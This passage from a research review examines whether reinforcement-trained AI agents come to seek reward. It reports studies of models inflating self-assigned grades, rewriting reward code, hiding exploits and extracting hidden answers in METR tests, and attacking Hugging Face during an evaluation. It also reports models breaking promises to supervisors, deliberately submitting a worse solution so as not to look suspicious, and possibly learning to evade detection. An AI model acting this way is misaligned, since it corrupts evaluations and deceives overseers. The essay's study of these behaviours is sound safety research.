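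*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares the coin agent with a medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Both systems gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The coin agent supports Turner's view, since it pursued neither its designers' goal nor its reward. But it is only one small agent in one game, so it shows that training can produce such a goal, not that it usually will.

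Cohen discussed a similar example on the Hear This Idea podcast and said he sees such an agent as too closed-minded. He thinks that the first time the goal isn't on the right-hand side, a good learner would try whichever of the two seemed the more plausible source of reward, and switch if no reward followed. He expects agents that can't do this to be less capable, which would limit how advanced they can become. He also noted that an agent in some of these experiments may no longer see any reward during the test, and would then be unable to notice its mistake.

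### Learning what counts as success

Cohen's main reply to Turner starts from a similar thought. He suggests setting aside the word "reward" and returning to his agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent must treat some observation, probably the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent may be able to interfere with. For example, a chat assistant that has learned to work towards hearing "perfect, that's great" could arrange for its microphone to pick up those words.

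He also argues, more simply, that an agent seems unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Others say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning. He thinks the two descriptions are equivalent, but he prefers his own because it draws attention to how strong a bias the program needs to never consider anything else.

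His argument shows that an agent able to master new tasks has to get information about its goal from what it observes. But it doesn't follow that the agent will try to maximise that observation. A value learner also uses rewards as evidence about its goal, but a well-designed one learns nothing from a reward it has forged.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, makes a similar distinction for animals and people. When a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, a standard learning rule computes

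$$\delta=r+V(s')-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is how much value the mouse expected on hearing the sound, and $V(s')$ is how much it expects after finding the cheese. If the mouse expected nothing and the cheese gives a reward of 1, $\delta$ is 1, and the sound comes to predict value. In this rule, reward teaches the mouse. Ordinary theory also makes reward the thing the mouse is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx proposes that these roles come apart in natural minds. A reward signal is evidence about some underlying value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance, and the underlying value is what the mind pursues. Someone who knows that a reward is artificial can disregard it, as we disregard an optical illusion once we know how it works.

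If that is right, a rational agent of this kind won't tamper with its own reward, but a biased signal can still mislead it. If the underlying value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, more experience won't correct the error.

Cohen's argument leaves open whether training produces an agent that treats the score as its target or one that treats it as evidence of a target. The two kinds of agent behave alike as long as nobody can interfere with the score. If interference is possible during training and earns more reward, training favours the first kind.

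Cohen also answers the comparison with evolution. He says that evolution is slow and can select among tendencies only through real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved in response to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations in which an old shortcut fails, before the agent encounters one in reality. He therefore expects better algorithms to discard substitutes for reward much faster than evolution has.

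Even if no single training run is likely to produce a reward maximiser, researchers are searching for methods that come closer to producing one. They compare training methods by how much reward the resulting agents collect, how little data and computing power they need, and how many kinds of task they can handle. For example, a method whose agents kept running past coins that had been moved would lose to a method whose agents went to the coins.

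This argument gives a reason to expect fewer mistakes like the one with the coin. It gives less reason to expect that agents will come to want reward, because Turner's point about selection also applies to methods. On a benchmark where cheating is impossible, an agent that cares only about the task does as well as one that cares only about its score. Researchers would favour methods that produce score-seeking agents only if their tests let those agents do better.

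### Do powerful agents converge towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in 2026, plans to study the risks of advanced AI through variants of AIXI. Its founders believe that agents that keep learning by reinforcement over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. They argue that today's systems already look more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learners, whose guarantees typically assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. A theory of safety has to deal with fatal mistakes, and AIXI's hypotheses include environments where they are possible.

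They say the claim needs more rigor, and they are unsure how closely real agents will converge or by what route. They also don't know how best to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, or how limits on computing power affect the preference for simple hypotheses. One of the founders provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence, which could be true even if no real agent ever came close to AIXI.

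A commenter on the announcement by AIXI Labs finds it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to expect this of the systems that developers build with the training methods they favour. AIXI solves the problem of maximising a given reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to draw out behaviour they want. They would have good reason to abandon a method if it produced agents that ignored the signal's purpose.

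On this view, current practice reflects that need. Developers pretrain a model on human text, which makes it easier to predict how the model will generalise. They then train it in short episodes, which are easy to judge, with a fairly secure reward channel. The commenter grants that developers may move on to longer tasks, but argues that they will still have to convey what they want, whatever method they use. The commenter adds that people know their senses depend on physical organs and still learn what other people want.

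The commenter would be more persuaded by a sequence of agents that resembles existing systems. Each agent would be better than the last at working out and doing what a person wants, until one suddenly ignored the person's signals, as AIXI does. Nobody in the discussion offers such a sequence.

AIXI Labs says that language models are the best known approximation to AIXI, in reply to a separate worry that the research might speed up AI development. Language models most clearly resemble the part of AIXI that predicts, whereas AIXI seeks reward because of the part that plans. A model could get ever closer to ideal prediction without acquiring a planner like AIXI's. Reinforcement learning might add one, but researchers would have to examine trained models to show that it does.

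### Three claims about a high score

Reports that a model has "hacked its reward" can mean quite different things.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The system exploited a flaw in the scoring | It scores well without doing the task as intended |
| It interfered with the scoring process | It changes the grader, the recorded score or what the grader sees |
| It values reward for its own sake | It chooses reward over the task, even when the reward will bring it nothing else |

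Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, which is close to the third claim. Neither of the first two claims implies the third. For example, a student may copy answers out of laziness or to get into medical school, and few students who cheat care about marks for their own sake.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) includes a very simple case of the first claim. The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. They added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores, to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to use the word sooner than models that didn't, but both kinds ended up using it in nearly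 every response.

Given Skalse and colleagues' results on hackable rewards, we would expect something like this. Responses with "absolutely" tended to score above the baseline, so each update made the word more likely, whether or not the model knew it had a reward.

### Letting a model mark its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control over their own scores. They first proved a result about an ideal agent. If one action always produces a reward of 1, while honest work brings at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average, then that action is better at every step by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent discounts the future. This result identifies the best policy, but not whether a real model will learn it.

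To find out, they trained two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

- In the *control* version, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was.
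- In the *honest* version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
- In the *self-grade* version, the model's own grade was the reward.

The second and third versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the grade's effect on the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the self-grade version, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. In the control version, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

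Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the self-grade version and about 0.55 in the honest version, so the models were already overconfident when they had nothing to gain. For film reviews, inflation in the self-grade version was much lower, at about 0.20. The measure of accuracy may account for some of the gap. It scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can get a low mark.

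Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and overstate its performance at the same time.

The experiment supports a mild form of the second claim. The models falsified the measurement, but the researchers had let them assign the grades. It provides no evidence for or against the third claim. Each update made high grades more likely because they came with high rewards, and this would happen even in a network with no concept of reward. Africa and Ting add that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy them.

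In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues studied a less artificial form of tampering. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating, beginning with flattery. Some of the models later rewrote the code that calculated their reward. They did so only rarely, but their training had not included this kind of cheating.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating in the company's production coding environments. As Højmark and colleagues describe this work, rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, tells the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable. The model may then cheat just as much and earn the same rewards, yet learn less general misbehaviour. What a model comes to pursue therefore seems to depend on the context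 in which it is rewarded as well as on the rewards themselves.

### Cheating on a test of ability

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found behaviour relevant to the first claim while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

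The estimate of its ability depends heavily on what one does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The largest is more than twenty times the smallest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

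In both examples the model exploited a weakness to get information it wasn't meant to have, and in the first it came close to interfering with the scorer. But neither example shows whether the model was pursuing a high score or trying to finish the assigned task by any means that worked.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent might want to understand its scorer so that it can pass, whether or not it cares about reward beyond that.

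### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure the motive more directly. They say a model seeks reward to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that aims only to help its user, and knows what the user likes, should write the same program whatever the grader rewards.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often detect that this is a test. One model generated a statement that it would side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained each model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the preference as a fact. These documents described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour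 to copy.

An early version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders would read that European law favoured some style of code, conclude that the leaders must support the law, and adopt that style. So the final version sets two parties against each other. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the opposite. In a second set, they swap. If $R$ is how often the model then produces $f$, the gap is

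$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The features were mostly stylistic choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks. They attribute this to that version's training rather than to the method, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

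Another test used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read about authority.

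One task tests honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish the job. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed that rate a great deal. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

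Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

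These results count against a simple reading of Turner's argument, because they show that reinforcement learning can produce models that represent what their grader rewards and act on it, even when their developers want something else. The results fit his later remark about pretraining fairly well, since a language model has the concept of a grader before it receives any reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping it get reward.

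The study has important limits. The upward trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short. The rise was also weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training a good deal before the method worked, so if they found no gap in a new model, they couldn't be sure that the model didn't seek reward. Further training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

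### Wanting reward and finding it useful

Even a large gap doesn't establish that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which pursue it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. The researchers' method can't tell the two apart, because both do what they believe the grader rewards.

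A third possibility is that training strengthened the rule "find out what the grader checks, and do that", which the model now follows out of habit, without pursuing any further goal. The models in the experiment followed the grader's preference about quotation marks even though they earned no reward for doing so.

The three should behave differently if reward stops being useful. Suppose a model believed that a grader would still score its work, but that nobody would look at the score or use it to train or select models. An instrumental reward-seeker would stop trying to score well, while a terminal one would keep trying. A model acting from habit might keep trying too, so a further test would offer a way to raise the score that was unlike anything in training and meant doing the task less well. If the model took it, habit would be a poor explanation. The reward would also have to conflict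 with what users and developers want, since otherwise a model that wanted to help them would act the same way.

Behaviour that looks like modesty could fit any of these motives. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". It may have given up some of its score to protect a later reward, or something else that being caught would have put at risk.

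A capable model may also realise that researchers have planted a belief in it, and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.
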